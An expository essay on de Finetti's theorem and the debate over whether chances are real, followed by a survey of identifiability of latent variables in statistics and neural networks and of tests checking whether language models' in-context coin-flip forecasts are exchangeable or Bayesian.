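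People can also be wrong about chances. As cubefox points out, it makes sense to say "I thought the probability was low, but it was actually high", which would be a contradiction if "probability" meant the speaker's own degree of belief. Schwarz answers by extending a person's credences from sequences of flips to pairs of a sequence and a value of θ. The person's original credences fix her credence in every pair. She can now be confident that the coin favours heads, allow that she may be mistaken, and deny that the chance would change if she changed her mind. Schwarz calls this *quasi-realism*, because the person can say most of what a realist says without accepting the realist's picture of the world.

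Quasi-realism has trouble with people who start from very different symmetries. From the same evidence, one scientist might conclude that an isotope's half-life is 42 seconds and another that it is 42 years. Each can call the other wrong, but only by the standard of her own credences. Schwarz suggests treating some priors as irrational by an objective standard. Someone would have to supply that standard, and the objectivity that realists find in chances would then come from it.

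In *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* (1980), the philosopher David Lewis described a norm linking credence to chance, which he called the *Principal Principle*. Roughly, if a person knows that the chance of heads is 0.6, and knows nothing else about how the flip will turn out, her credence in heads should be 0.6. A realist may argue that credence can't be required to match chance unless chances exist. However, the same equation holds automatically in de Finetti's representation. The parameter θ enters the integral as the probability of heads given θ, so a person who supposes that θ is 0.6 must give heads a probability of 0.6. Schwarz counts this in de Finetti's favour, because de Finetti can derive a norm that the realist has to accept without explanation.

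Realists can use exchangeability for the same purpose. Barrett and Chen (2025), in *Algorithmic Randomness, Exchangeability, and the Principal Principle*, derive Lewis's norm by combining exchangeable credences with laws of nature that restrict which histories are possible. They use Martin-Löf's definition of randomness, on which an infinite sequence is random if it passes every statistical test a computer could carry out. For the coin, such a law might allow only random sequences in which 60% of the flips are heads in the long run, which would make the chance of heads part of the law. A person with exchangeable credences who accepted this law would have to put her whole mixing measure on 0.6, so her credence in heads on each flip would be 0.6.

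Other realists think of a chance as a *propensity*, a physical tendency to produce a certain result. Herrmann and colleagues think this resembles adding a mysterious force to physics, because a coin flipped twice in exactly the same way would probably land the same way both times. cubefox replies that a vase is fragile before anyone drops it, and that nobody regards its fragility as a mysterious force. The comparison only partly works, because a coin flipped in one exact way would simply land heads or tails. A 60% tendency has to belong to the coin together with the varied ways in which people flip it.

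Such a tendency could still be a fact about the world. Schwarz mentions the method of arbitrary functions, which he thinks has an affinity with de Finetti's approach. Tiny differences in speed and spin change how a coin lands, so almost any smooth spread of speeds and spins gives roughly the same share of heads. The share would be stable even if nobody had beliefs about it. That may be all a realist about the coin's bias needs, although the share isn't a basic chance, since each flip is determined.

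Quantum mechanics is the hard case for the sceptic, because it gives only probabilities for many measurements. Herrmann and colleagues mostly set it aside, and several commenters objected. One, quiet_NaN, agrees that uncertainty about a face-down card comes from ignorance, but thinks that uncertainty about a quantum measurement is in the world unless someone complicates the theory to remove it. In David Bohm's theory, particles move deterministically from starting positions that nobody knows. In Hugh Everett's, every possible result occurs in some branch of the universe, and Herrmann notes that Everett himself thought his theory contained no probabilities. In the GRW theory, named after the physicists Ghirardi, Rimini and Weber, quantum states collapse at random, so chances are part of the basic laws.

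Herrmann grants that anyone who gives theories like GRW some credence shouldn't rule out real chances. Subjectivists can also account for quantum mechanics, as Berkovitz (2011) does in *The World According to De Finetti* by applying de Finetti's interpretation to it. But de Finetti's theorem can't help to choose between physical theories such as GRW and Bohm's, because a person with exchangeable credences about a long series of identical measurements would make the same forecasts whichever was true.

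The last reply is that exchangeability depends on what a person knows. A commenter called transhumanist_atom_understander observes that people with more or less information than usual may not have exchangeable credences about coin flips. Someone who had measured the speed and spin of each flip would forecast each one separately and wouldn't need an unknown bias. A realist might conclude that the facts of the situation determine whether a judgement of exchangeability is sound. De Finetti saw the same dependence as another reason not to regard probability as a property of the coin. Both are partly right. The parameter θ belongs to the coin as seen by someone with limited information, but that person's judgement that order doesn't matter can still lead to poor forecasts.

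### A hundred alternating results

Suppose that a device prints a hundred digits in strict alternation, starting 0101. An observer who doesn't know how it works has exchangeable credences and a uniform prior over θ, the bias towards 1. After seeing fifty 0s and fifty 1s, her posterior is Beta(51, 51), the beta distribution proportional to θ⁵⁰(1 − θ)⁵⁰. Its mean is 0.5, and its standard deviation is about 0.05, down from 0.29 at the start. She has become confident that the bias is close to one half, although the next digit is certain to be 0.

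Log loss measures how badly she has forecast. Each result adds −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability she gave to what happened. A forecast of one half adds one bit, and a correct forecast made with certainty adds none. The observer's probability for the whole sequence is 50! × 50!/101!, or about 1 in 10³¹, so her total loss is about 103 bits. Someone who said "one half" every time would have a loss of 100 bits. She does slightly worse because, whenever the counts are unequal, she gives a higher probability to the result that has come up more often, and the other one comes next.

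Someone who knew the pattern would have almost no log loss, and even suspecting it would be enough to keep the loss small. Suppose another observer begins with 99% of her credence in the uniform mixture and 1% in strict alternation, divided equally between the sequence that starts with 0 and the one that starts with 1. After seven digits she considers alternation more likely than not, and her total loss over all hundred digits is less than 8 bits.

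The exchangeable observer cannot tell from her own calculations that the results alternate. Half of them are heads, as she forecast, and her average log loss is about one bit per result, as she would expect with a bias near one half. She considers every order of 50 heads and 50 tails equally probable, so perfect alternation surprises her no more than a jumble. Anyone who checked the order would notice the pattern at once. In 100 flips of a fair coin, the number of runs, or unbroken stretches of the same result, averages 50.5 and rarely exceeds 65, whereas this sequence has 100. Her posterior would be just as narrow after 50 heads and 50 tails in any other order, so her growing confidence in θ = 0.5 is not evidence of a real chance.

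De Finetti would have allowed her to change her mind. Berkovitz explains that de Finetti distinguished updating, in which a person keeps her opinion and applies it to new information, from revising, in which she gives the opinion up because she had judged carelessly or overlooked something. De Finetti thought real people do both, but his theorem covers only updating and gives no rule for when to revise.

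Schwarz draws a stronger conclusion, that a rational person wouldn't have exchangeable credences at all. H seems more likely than T to come next after sixteen flips that alternate HTHT and so on, but not after sixteen irregular flips with eight heads. Exchangeability requires her to consider these two sequences equally probable, because they contain the same number of heads. But then she would have to consider the first more probable than the second once an H was added to each. The longer sequences also contain the same number of heads, so her credences aren't exchangeable.

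According to a blog post by Schwarz, Skyrms and the philosopher Richard Jeffrey reply that a weaker symmetry, such as Markov exchangeability, can replace full exchangeability. If an observer starts with one uniform prior for the chance that a 1 follows a 0 and another for the chance that a 0 follows a 1, her total log loss on the hundred alternating digits is only about 12 bits. But she would predict poorly if a device printed 00110011 and so on, because 0 and 1 would each be followed by 0 about as often as by 1. She would grow confident that both chances were close to one half, although the device has no such chances.

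### Whether the symmetry fits

The theorem therefore concerns the form of a person's beliefs. If they have the symmetry, they are equivalent to uncertainty about a hidden parameter. Whether the symmetry suits the process she is forecasting is a separate question about the world. It suits a bent coin but not the alternating device. It also suits Pólya's urn, which has no fixed bias before the first draw, so even a perfect fit doesn't establish that a real chance produced the results. Evidence for that has to come from elsewhere, such as the coin's physical make-up or what happens when someone alters it.

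Schwarz suggests that chances nevertheless seem so real because of how human brains store credences. Storing a separate credence for every sequence of 50 flips would take more than a quadrillion numbers. A beta distribution takes only two, which are easy to update, and Schwarz conjectures that brains use something like it. People would then use the hidden parameter in their thinking, and they would believe in chances because their method of storage includes them, whether or not chances exist in the world. He cites no experiments to support this.

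Herrmann and colleagues raise a similar possibility about AI systems in *Chance is in the Map, not the Territory*. A system trained to predict observable events might use latent variables and treat some of them as real, as people do with chances, which could lead it to fail. They call the idea speculative. Such a failure could occur with the alternating device. A network trained only on flips of bent coins might keep forecasting about one half for it, using an internal variable that estimates a bias the device does not have.

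## When data settle which hidden variable lies behind them

De Finetti's theorem gives every exchangeable set of beliefs exactly one mixing measure, but it requires a sequence that could continue forever. Real records are finite, and researchers often want to recover something more complicated than one coin's bias. A latent variable is *identifiable* if the distribution of the data determines it, up to a stated set of transformations such as a change of units. If a variable isn't identifiable, a different one can fit the data just as well, even when the fit is exact. More data of the same kind can't help, because the definition already assumes that the researcher knows the distribution perfectly.

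### Coins that receive only two flips

Suppose that a factory makes several kinds of bent coin, and an inspector flips each coin twice. After millions of coins, she finds that 40% gave two heads, 40% gave two tails and 20% gave one of each. She proposes that half of the coins have a bias of 0.887 and half a bias of 0.113. The probability of two heads would then be

½ × 0.887² + ½ × 0.113² = 0.40.

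A colleague proposes that 40% of the coins have a bias of 0.974 and 60% have a bias of 0.184. He gets

0.4 × 0.974² + 0.6 × 0.184² = 0.40.

Half of all flips land heads under both proposals. This and the probability of two heads determine the probabilities of the other results, so the proposals agree on the probability of every result of two flips but disagree about the coins. If a coin gives one head and one tail, the inspector thinks it is equally likely to be of either kind, while her colleague is 90% sure that it favours tails.

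The two proposals predict different results once each coin is flipped a third time. The probability of three heads is 0.350 on the inspector's proposal and 0.374 on her colleague's. The difference is larger for two heads and a tail in any order. Her proposal predicts this result for 15% of coins, and his for only 8%. A few hundred coins flipped three times each would usually show which proposal was better, but no number of coins flipped only twice each would do so.

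The general rule follows from de Finetti's formula. Multiplying out θˢ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ˢ leaves only powers of θ up to the nth. For example, the probability of HT is the average of θ minus the average of θ². These averages are the *moments* of the mixing measure, and the kth moment is the probability of k heads in a row. So n flips per coin determine only the first n moments.

In the factory, two flips fix the first two moments at 0.5 and 0.4. The third can lie anywhere from 0.32 to 0.38. At the lower end, 37.5% of the coins never land heads and the rest have a bias of 0.8. At the upper end, 37.5% always land heads and the rest have a bias of 0.2.

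If the inspector knows that there are only two kinds of coin, three flips per coin are enough to identify them, since two biases and one proportion make three unknown numbers. With K kinds she needs 2K − 1 flips. Without that knowledge, three flips aren't enough. A beta distribution with a and b both equal to one third, which spreads the coins over every possible bias, also gives three heads a probability of 0.350. Its predictions first differ from those of the two kinds at the fourth flip, when the probability of four heads is 0.318 instead of 0.310. The same data can therefore identify the biases for someone who assumes two kinds of coin but not for someone who doesn't.

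Even an identifiable variable may require too much data to estimate in practice. Nguyen and Wei (2026), in *Optimal transport based theory for latent structured models*, review how quickly statisticians can estimate a mixing measure, which is the distribution of the hidden values. In one standard case, each observation is a hidden value plus normally distributed noise, and the hidden values can have any distribution within a bounded range. With n observations, the error in the estimated distribution of the data shrinks roughly like 1/√n, but the error for the hidden values shrinks, in the worst case, only like 1/√(log n). Halving the error for the hidden values then requires raising the number of observations to the fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion.

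### Hidden variables that always fit

A latent variable that explains why observations are correlated is easy to find. The philosophers Patrick Suppes and Mario Zanotti proved in 1981 that, for any finite set of two-valued observations, a latent variable that makes them independent exists exactly when the observations have a joint distribution. When there is a joint distribution, the latent variable can be the full list of results. Given the list, every result is certain, so learning one gives no new information about the others. This works even for two draws without replacement from an urn with one ball marked H and one marked T, which no mixture over a shared bias can reproduce.

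The condition fails only in strange cases. Suppose someone can flip any two of three coins together, but not all three at once, and the two always land on opposite sides. No joint distribution for all three coins can match these results, because at least two of the three would have to land on the same side. Some quantum measurements that nobody can make together also fail the condition.

Researchers try to explain data with latent variables that are simpler than the data, but many different sets of variables can fit equally well. Psychologists met this problem early in *factor analysis*, which treats each test score as a weighted sum of a few hidden factors plus noise. Suppose the factors are verbal and numerical ability, independent of each other and normally distributed with equal variance. Their sum (a general level of ability) and their difference (a tilt towards numbers) are also independent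 and normally distributed. Any weighted sum of the original pair is also a weighted sum of the new pair, with different weights, so the scores cannot show which pair lies behind them, however many people take the tests.

This freedom depends on the factors being normally distributed. If the factors are independent and at most one of them is normal, their sum and difference are not independent. *Independent component analysis* (ICA) uses this fact to recover the original factors, apart from their order, sign and scale. But it assumes that the observations are weighted sums of the factors, and the relation between a scene and the pixels of a photograph, for example, is more complicated.

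Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen proved in 1999 that independence is no longer enough to identify the hidden variables once their relation to the data may be nonlinear. For example, we can replace each person's height with its percentile in the population, and their weight with its percentile among people of exactly the same height. The two percentiles are independent, and together they determine the original measurements. Starting with weight and then ranking each person's height among people of the same weight gives another pair with the same properties. The data give no reason to prefer either pair as the hidden factors, and infinitely many other pairs fit equally well.

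Francesco Locatello and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2019 about networks that learn to separate the factors behind images. They showed that any set of two or more independent factors has infinitely many alternatives in which every new factor mixes all the old ones but the distribution of the data stays exactly the same. One such alternative comes from converting each factor to a normal distribution, rotating the results as in the example of verbal and numerical ability, and converting back.

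*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies this to the methods that researchers use on language models. An *autoencoder* is a network that turns its input into a set of numbers and then reconstructs the input from them. If someone remixes those numbers with any invertible function and has the second half of the network undo the remix first, the reconstruction is just as accurate. But if one number stood for speech and another for music, both might now stand for blends of the two. Low reconstruction error therefore gives no reason to prefer the first version. A further requirement, such as that most of the numbers be zero for any given input, narrows the choice but may leave more than one version.

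### What a change of setting adds

These negative results apply when all the data come from one distribution. Data from several settings can rule out some of the alternatives. Suppose that verbal and numerical ability are independent in two schools. Their variances are equal in the first school, but in the second, numerical ability has four times the variance of verbal ability. General level and tilt are then uncorrelated in the first school but have a correlation of 0.6 in the second. A researcher who assumes that the true factors are independent within every school can therefore reject general level and tilt.

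Ilyes Khemakhem and colleagues extended this idea to nonlinear relations in 2020. They assume that the researcher also observes an *auxiliary variable*, such as the school or the time of a recording, and that the factors are independent of each other given its value. Different values of the factors must produce different observations. Each factor's distribution must belong to an exponential family, a class that includes the normal and beta distributions. The auxiliary variable must also change these distributions in enough different ways. For two normal factors whose means and variances both change, it must take at least five values. The data then determine the factors up to limited transformations, and under somewhat stronger conditions only their order and individual scales remain undetermined. Although the researcher can check how many values the auxiliary variable takes, she can't directly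 check the independence assumption, because she never observes the factors.

Data from several settings can also show which of two variables causes the other. Suppose a faulty camera records each coin flip correctly 90% of the time. Data from a single coin cannot show whether the flip produces the record or the reverse, because any joint distribution of two variables can be factored in either order. Adding data from a second coin can reveal the direction.

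| | Coin with bias 0.2 | Coin with bias 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that a flip lands heads | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Probability that the camera records heads when the flip lands heads | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Probability that the camera records heads | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| Probability that the flip landed heads when the camera records heads | 0.69 | 0.97 |

If the flip causes the record, only the coin's bias has changed, and the camera works as before. If the record caused the flip, the records and how the flips depend on them would both have to change, in exactly the proportion needed to produce the same data.

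Guo and colleagues used this reasoning to extend de Finetti's theorem in *Causal de Finetti* (2022). They consider an infinite sequence of pairs, here a flip and its record, in which the order of the pairs doesn't matter. They add the condition that, given all the flips so far, the records so far don't help predict the next flip. The sequence is then a mixture with two independent hidden parameters. One governs the flips and corresponds to the coin's bias, and the other governs the records given the flips and corresponds to the camera's accuracy.

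Reizinger, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning*, proved that the causal direction is identifiable even if only one of the two parameters varies between settings. For example, a researcher may use different coins with one camera, or different cameras with one coin. When neither parameter varies, which is the special case of independent data, the direction stays unknown. They also showed that an established method for recovering hidden factors from data that change over time relies on the same kind of variation.

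The conclusion depends on the parameters being independent. If the factory paired its most biased coins with its worst cameras, the simple pattern in the table would disappear. The theorem also compares only two accounts, one in which the flip causes the record and one in which the record causes the flip. Neither allows for a third variable that causes both.

### Networks that make the same predictions

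*Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two properties that people may mean when they call a network's internal variables identifiable. The variables are *statistically identifiable* if training the same model again would produce the same ones, up to a simple transformation. They are *structurally identifiable* if they match some hidden component of the process that generated the data. The main theorems about language models concern statistical identifiability.

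A language model predicts the next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. Its last step uses a vector (a list of numbers) f(x) for the text x so far, and another vector g(y) for each possible token y. The probability of y is proportional to exp(f(x) · g(y)), where the dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, consider two such models whose vectors have the same length. If the models make the same predictions after every text, then under one further condition, one model's f(x) equals the other's multiplied by an invertible matrix that is the same for every text.

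The proof starts from the logarithm of the ratio of two tokens' probabilities, which for tokens a and b is (g(a) − g(b)) · f(x). Both models give the same probabilities, so this number is the same for both. M suitable pairs of tokens give M such equations, enough to solve for one model's f(x) in terms of the other's. The further condition, *diversity*, is that the differences g(a) − g(b) point in M independent directions, which requires at least M + 1 tokens. A large language model has tens of thousands of tokens, usually far more than the number of entries in each vector.

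The coin network has only two tokens, H and T, so the theorem covers it only if f(x) is a single number. That number must then be proportional to the log-odds of heads. If f(x) had two entries, some direction in it would not affect the predictions. One network could store the number of flips so far in that direction, and another could fill it with noise.

Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) proved in *All or None* that, even without the diversity condition, if two models make the same predictions, the parts of f(x) that affect those predictions agree up to a linear transformation. The other parts can differ in any way. The result holds even if the two models' vectors have different numbers of dimensions. They use it to explain why the difference between a model's vectors for "easy" and "easiest" is often parallel to the difference between its vectors for "lucky" and "luckiest". Within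 the parts that affect predictions, these differences are parallel exactly when the log-ratio of the probabilities of "easy" and "easiest" is the same fixed multiple of the log-ratio for "lucky" and "luckiest" after every text. The parallel geometry is therefore equivalent to a regularity in the predictions, which could in principle also hold for four random strings of letters.

They prove a similar result for a kind of probe. Suppose a linear probe on f(x) can recover the probabilities of "yes" and "no" that the model would give if the text were followed by the question "Is the text written in English?" If the probe and the answer to the question both depend only on the parts of f(x) that affect predictions, then every model with the same predictions has such a probe. Otherwise, a probe that works on one model may fail on another. An instrumentalist can take this as support, since the variable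 belongs to the predictions rather than to any particular network. A realist can reply that the predictions have this regularity because some texts really are in English.

Real models never agree exactly, and approximate agreement guarantees much less about how their internal vectors are related. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) measure the difference between two models by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average extra log loss from forecasting with one model when the data follow the other. They prove that this divergence can be arbitrarily small while no linear transformation comes close to matching the models' vectors.

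Their construction uses networks that classify inputs. One network might place the vectors for pictures of cats next to those for dogs, and another might place them next to those for trucks. If both networks are nearly certain that each cat is a cat, their arrangements affect only the tiny probabilities of the wrong answers. Changing the probability of "truck" from one in a million to one in a billion hardly alters the KL divergence. But it changes the logarithm of that probability by about 7, and the proof of exact agreement depends on logarithms. Nielsen and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and found substantial differences of this sort between networks that performed about equally well.

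They also define a stricter distance, based on differences in log-probabilities, and prove that models that are close by this measure do have similar vectors. In their experiments on artificial data, wider networks were closer by this measure and had more similar vectors. Roeder and colleagues had found that separately trained networks came closer to a linear match with more data, greater capacity and longer training. So similarity between large networks may depend a good deal on how they are trained, which none of these theorems describes.

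The theorems so far concern only the last vector before the prediction, but researchers often probe earlier layers. Nelson and colleagues extend the results to those layers for models whose outputs are identifiable. If the later layers stretch or shrink distances between nearby activations by a factor of at most 1 + L, the activations of two trained networks match after a rotation, reflection or shift, with an error of at most a constant times √(2L + L²). The match is exact if there is no distortion, but a distortion of only 1% allows an error of 0.14 times the constant. They acknowledge that the condition is hard to test, though some common training techniques push networks towards it.

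A rotation can still mix every variable with every other. Nelson and colleagues show that independent component analysis (ICA) can remove most of this ambiguity if the activations have suitably independent, non-normal components. To get from statistical to structural identifiability, they must further assume that the real process behind the data also distorts distances little. When they applied ICA to a large network trained on microscope images of cells, it separated biological differences from *batch effects*, which arise because laboratories process samples in separate groups. This separation improved predictions on new data. Batch effects are known features of how the images were made, so there is a reason beyond the model's fit to the data to think that the variables match something in the world.

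### Variables that every rival must contain

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when two models that make the same predictions must share a latent variable, whatever their internal design. They imagine two people, Alice and Bob, who agree on the probabilities of two observations, X₁ and X₂. Each has a latent variable that makes X₁ and X₂ independent once its value is known. Wentworth and Lorell call this *mediation*. For example, a coin's bias mediates between two batches of flips. Alice wants a guarantee that her variable is a function of Bob's, so that knowing the value of his would be enough to work out hers.

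She has this guarantee exactly when her variable also has *redundancy*, meaning that either observation alone determines its value. A variable with both properties is a *natural latent*. Redundancy suffices because if X₁ and X₂ each determine the value of Alice's variable, they share that information, and Bob's variable must contain it too, since his variable accounts for everything they share. The converse uses the trick of Suppes and Zanotti. Bob can choose X₁ itself as his latent variable, since X₁ and X₂ are trivially independent once X₁ is known. If Alice's variable is a function of Bob's whatever he chooses, it must be a function of X₁, and by the same reasoning a function of X₂.

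Exact natural latents are rare because X₁ and X₂ must share some feature with certainty and be independent given its value. Approximate ones are more plausible. Wentworth and Lorell's example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. Any moderately large portion of the gas gives nearly the same reading, and given the temperature, the detailed states of distant portions are nearly independent.

They measure the error in bits of *entropy*, the uncertainty that remains about one variable when another is known. If redundancy fails by at most ε bits for each observation and mediation holds exactly, knowing Bob's variable leaves at most 2ε bits of uncertainty about Alice's. In their worked example, someone with a uniform prior over a coin's bias flips the coin in two batches of 1,000 and notes which side came up more often in each. The second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority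 in the first. By this bound, knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that majority, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin flip.

For the factory's coins, the strength of the guarantee depends on how many flips X₁ and X₂ each contain. Suppose each is a single flip, and Alice's variable is which of the inspector's two equally common kinds the coin belongs to. One flip leaves 0.51 bits of uncertainty about the kind, so the bound is 1.02 bits. The kind has only 1 bit of uncertainty to begin with, so the theorem guarantees nothing. This is consistent with the colleague's different account of the coins. If X₁ and X₂ are batches of 1,000 flips, either batch reveals the kind almost perfectly, and any rival account that explains the flips must contain it. But no finite batch reveals a coin's bias to every decimal place, so redundancy holds much better for a rounded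 bias, or for which side the coin favours, than for the exact number in de Finetti's integral.

The guarantee also requires Alice and Bob to agree on the predictions and on how to divide the world into X₁ and X₂. It covers only rival variables that fully explain the dependence between X₁ and X₂. An exact natural latent is a function of X₁ alone. This makes it easy to translate between models, but it also lets an instrumentalist accept every natural latent as a summary of observations, without believing in anything behind them.

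### From a unique variable to a real one

Psychologists have argued for decades over whether the traits in their models are more than such summaries. *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010) quotes the statistician Brian Everitt, who complained in 1984 that investigators name their factors and then treat them as real. In his view, describing verbal ability as whatever certain tests have in common is only shorthand for the correlations between those tests. He still thought latent variables were useful for stating and testing theories.

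Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden replied to this attitude in their 2003 paper by distinguishing two kinds of model. In a *formative* model, researchers construct the latent variable from its indicators. They might compute a person's socioeconomic status from her income and education, for example, without supposing that her status caused her salary. Such a variable can be just a summary. In a *reflective* model, the trait produces the answers, so two people answer differently because they differ in intelligence. Borsboom and colleagues argue that anyone who reads a reflective model causally is committed to realism about the trait, since a trait that doesn't exist can't cause anything.

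That argument shows what a psychologist must believe if she takes her model literally, but not whether she should take it literally. The model fits the data equally well if she treats the trait as a way of describing correlations. Borsboom and colleagues also point out that the data usually come from different people measured at one time. A single trait may account for the differences between people even if nothing corresponding to it operates within any one of them.

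Identifiability strengthens the realist's position by ruling out rival latent variables. If two latent variables fit equally well but imply different things about the coins, at most one can be right, and the data give no reason to choose between them. But the theorems rule out rivals only within a class of models that all contain a latent variable of the required kind. Joshi and colleagues note that ICA doesn't even need hidden sources. A statistician can describe it as a search for the most independent combinations of the observed variables and, in the linear case, get the same answer.

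Joshi and colleagues conclude that identifiability concerns which structure researchers can recover, not which entities exist, a view close to structural realism. The structure researchers can recover also depends on what varies in the data. If sentiment and topic always change together in a collection of texts, no method can separate them using that collection, and a researcher may find one variable where they would have found two in another collection.

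An answer can be wrong even when it is the only one that fits the data. A researcher might record many long runs, each from a new Pólya urn, and assume that each run comes from a coin with a fixed bias. Only a uniform distribution of biases would then fit, although none of the urns had a bias when its run began.

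## Whether language models' probabilities fit any hidden parameter

A language model's probabilities for coin flips may fit no hidden bias, even when the coin that produced the data has one, which is the opposite of the problem with the Pólya urns. If the model's probabilities are exchangeable for sequences of any length, then by de Finetti's theorem it forecasts exactly like someone learning about a fixed, unknown bias. Otherwise, no distribution over biases reproduces its probabilities, and saying that the model has an "estimate of the bias" describes its predictions approximately at best.

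A model can therefore fail this test. The test makes sense only for data whose order carries no information, such as flips of one coin or patients in a randomised trial. So researchers put an unordered sample in the prompt and study the model's forecasts for further items. They call this *in-context learning* because the model picks up a pattern from the prompt without any change to its weights.

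### A forecast that moves without new data

Testing exchangeability directly would mean comparing a great many reorderings, since even ten flips with five heads have 252 possible orders. Researchers can test the martingale property instead, because all exchangeable forecasts have it. After n flips, it requires that for every k

P(flip n + k is heads | first n flips) = P(flip n + 1 is heads | first n flips).

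The model gives the right side directly. To estimate the left side, a researcher has the model *impute* the flips in between by drawing each from its own forecast and adding it to the prompt. The researcher repeats this many times and averages the forecasts for flip n + k.

Suppose a model is given the results of eight coin flips, six of them heads, and assigns a probability of 0.7 to heads on the ninth. A ninth result is then sampled from that forecast and added to the model's input. If the model follows the rule of Pólya's urn, its probability of heads on the tenth flip is 8/11 after a sampled head and 7/11 after a sampled tail. The average is 0.7 × 8/11 + 0.3 × 7/11 = 0.7, the same as before. A second model also starts at 0.7 but moves to 0.78 after a sampled head and 0.65 after a sampled tail, so its average is 0.7 × 0.78 + 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.741. Its average forecast has risen by about four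 percentage points without any new data from the coin.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, call such a shift an *introspective hallucination*. In their example, a company has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a headache drug trial and uses a language model to fill in the rest. If the martingale property fails, the prediction for a patient can depend on whether the model fills in that patient's result first or last, though the design of the trial makes the order irrelevant.

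If a model's forecasts fail the martingale test, they aren't exchangeable, so no mixing measure fits them. Passing the test doesn't guarantee that a mixing measure exists, because forecasts can have the martingale property without being exchangeable.

### Tests on coins, numbers and patients

An early systematic test by Falck and colleagues used three kinds of artificial data. The coin flips had a bias of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. The numerical data came from a bell curve with a variance of 1 and a mean of −1, 0 or 1. The clinical data were invented patient records in which 30% of patients without a fever and 70% of patients with one had a certain disease. For the flips and numbers, the prompt contained 20, 50 or 100 items, described as independent draws from one distribution. The model then generated 200 continuations, either half or twice as long as the sample. The clinical sample had 80 records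 according to the paper's main text and 100 according to its appendix, and the continuations were half as long as the sample.

The models were Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some of the tests, GPT-4. One statistic compared the first half of each model's continuation with the second half, to detect drift. The other checked whether an item was as closely related to the item right after it as to later ones. The same procedure was run on a Bayesian forecaster with a vague prior, and a model failed if its result fell outside the forecaster's normal range. The choice of prior had little effect on this range. With 50 flips, a very different prior changed it by only about 0.0001.

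Most models passed on short continuations of coin flips, except GPT-4 on two of the three biases and the smaller GPT-3, which was generally poor at learning from a prompt. Failures became more common when the continuation was twice as long as the sample. When Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B generated 1,000 flips from a sample of 100, both drifted steadily towards one side of the coin.

Falck and colleagues expected models to have some trouble with long continuations because small errors accumulate. If a model has a 1% chance of error at each step, the chance of at least one error is 22% over 25 steps and 63% over 100. They therefore concentrated on fairly short continuations and discarded outlying runs. Even so, both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed on short continuations of the clinical data. Numbers are harder than coin flips because a model has to produce each one in several tokens. On the numerical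 data with a mean of −1, every model they tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed with a sample of 100 and a continuation of 50. With a mean of 0, many models seemed to pass.

GPT-3.5's result on the numerical data shows that a pass can mean little. A Bayesian who knew that the variance was 1 would generate numbers with a variance slightly above 1, because she would also be uncertain about the mean. GPT-3.5's numbers had a variance of about 0.71, so no such Bayesian could have produced them.

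A model's uncertainty about the bias can also be estimated from its continuations, as in the martingale posteriors of Fong and colleagues. After n flips, a Bayesian's uncertainty is roughly proportional to 1/√n. The uncertainty of Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 shrank more slowly. GPT-3.5's was too small after a few flips and too large after many. A prior concentrated near the true bias could explain the small early uncertainty, but it would also reduce the later uncertainty, so no fixed prior explains both.

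GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generally did worst. They were the only models with *instruction tuning*, further training to follow users' requests, so this training may have made their forecasts less coherent. Training the smaller GPT-3 on 10,000 sequences of coin flips improved its results, but it still didn't pass every check. All of these models date from 2023 or earlier.

### Priors, recent flips and overshooting

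A coherent forecaster can still forecast badly if she starts from a poor prior. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the prior from the updating. They gave several small open models 50 versions of a prompt such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on", with no earlier flips. Every model favoured heads. Stating the coin's bias in the prompt made little difference to the models without instruction tuning, which generally gave heads a probability between 60% and 80% whatever the stated figure. If these models use a variable for the coin's bias to forecast, the stated figure apparently did not set it. Instruction-tuned models did somewhat better, especially for coins that always or never landed heads.

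Including coin flips in the prompt affected the forecasts more than stating the coin's bias. Three flips improved the forecasts considerably, though even 100 did not make them fully match the coin's bias. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the models update in a roughly Bayesian way and that most of the error comes from the models' priors. They do not claim that the models are explicitly Bayesian, only that the forecasts behave that way.

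Their own results fit the word "Bayesian" only with qualification. In one experiment, the coin's bias changed from 0.75 to 0.25 after 50 flips. The models' forecasts didn't match ordinary updating on a fixed bias, but they did match a modified rule that keeps one weight for heads and one for tails. At each flip, the rule multiplies both weights by a discount factor γ and adds 1 to the weight of the side that came up. The forecast is heads' share of the total weight. With γ = 1, this is the rule of Pólya's urn. The best-fitting values ranged from 0.31 for the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B to 0.91 for the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B. The total weight can't grow much beyond 1/(1 − γ), so even Mistral's forecasts relied on the equivalent of about 11 flips.

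Discounting older flips is reasonable for someone who suspects that the coin may change, but it makes the forecasts depend on the order of the flips. With Llama-3.1-8B's discount factor of 0.88 and starting weights of 1, the rule gives heads a probability of 0.42 after three heads and then three tails, and 0.58 after three tails and then three heads. These forecasts aren't exchangeable, so no distribution over fixed coin biases fits them.

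The discounted rule nevertheless has the martingale property. If the forecast is 0.7, an imputed head raises it and an imputed tail lowers it, and the average change is zero. The forecast can never settle at 0.7, however, because the newest flip always has a substantial share of the weight. Gupta and colleagues did not simulate long continuations, but their rule implies that every simulation would eventually become an unbroken run, of heads in 70% of cases and of tails in 30%. The hidden parameter that these forecasts imply is therefore always 0 or 1, which is not a sensible estimate of a bent coin's bias.

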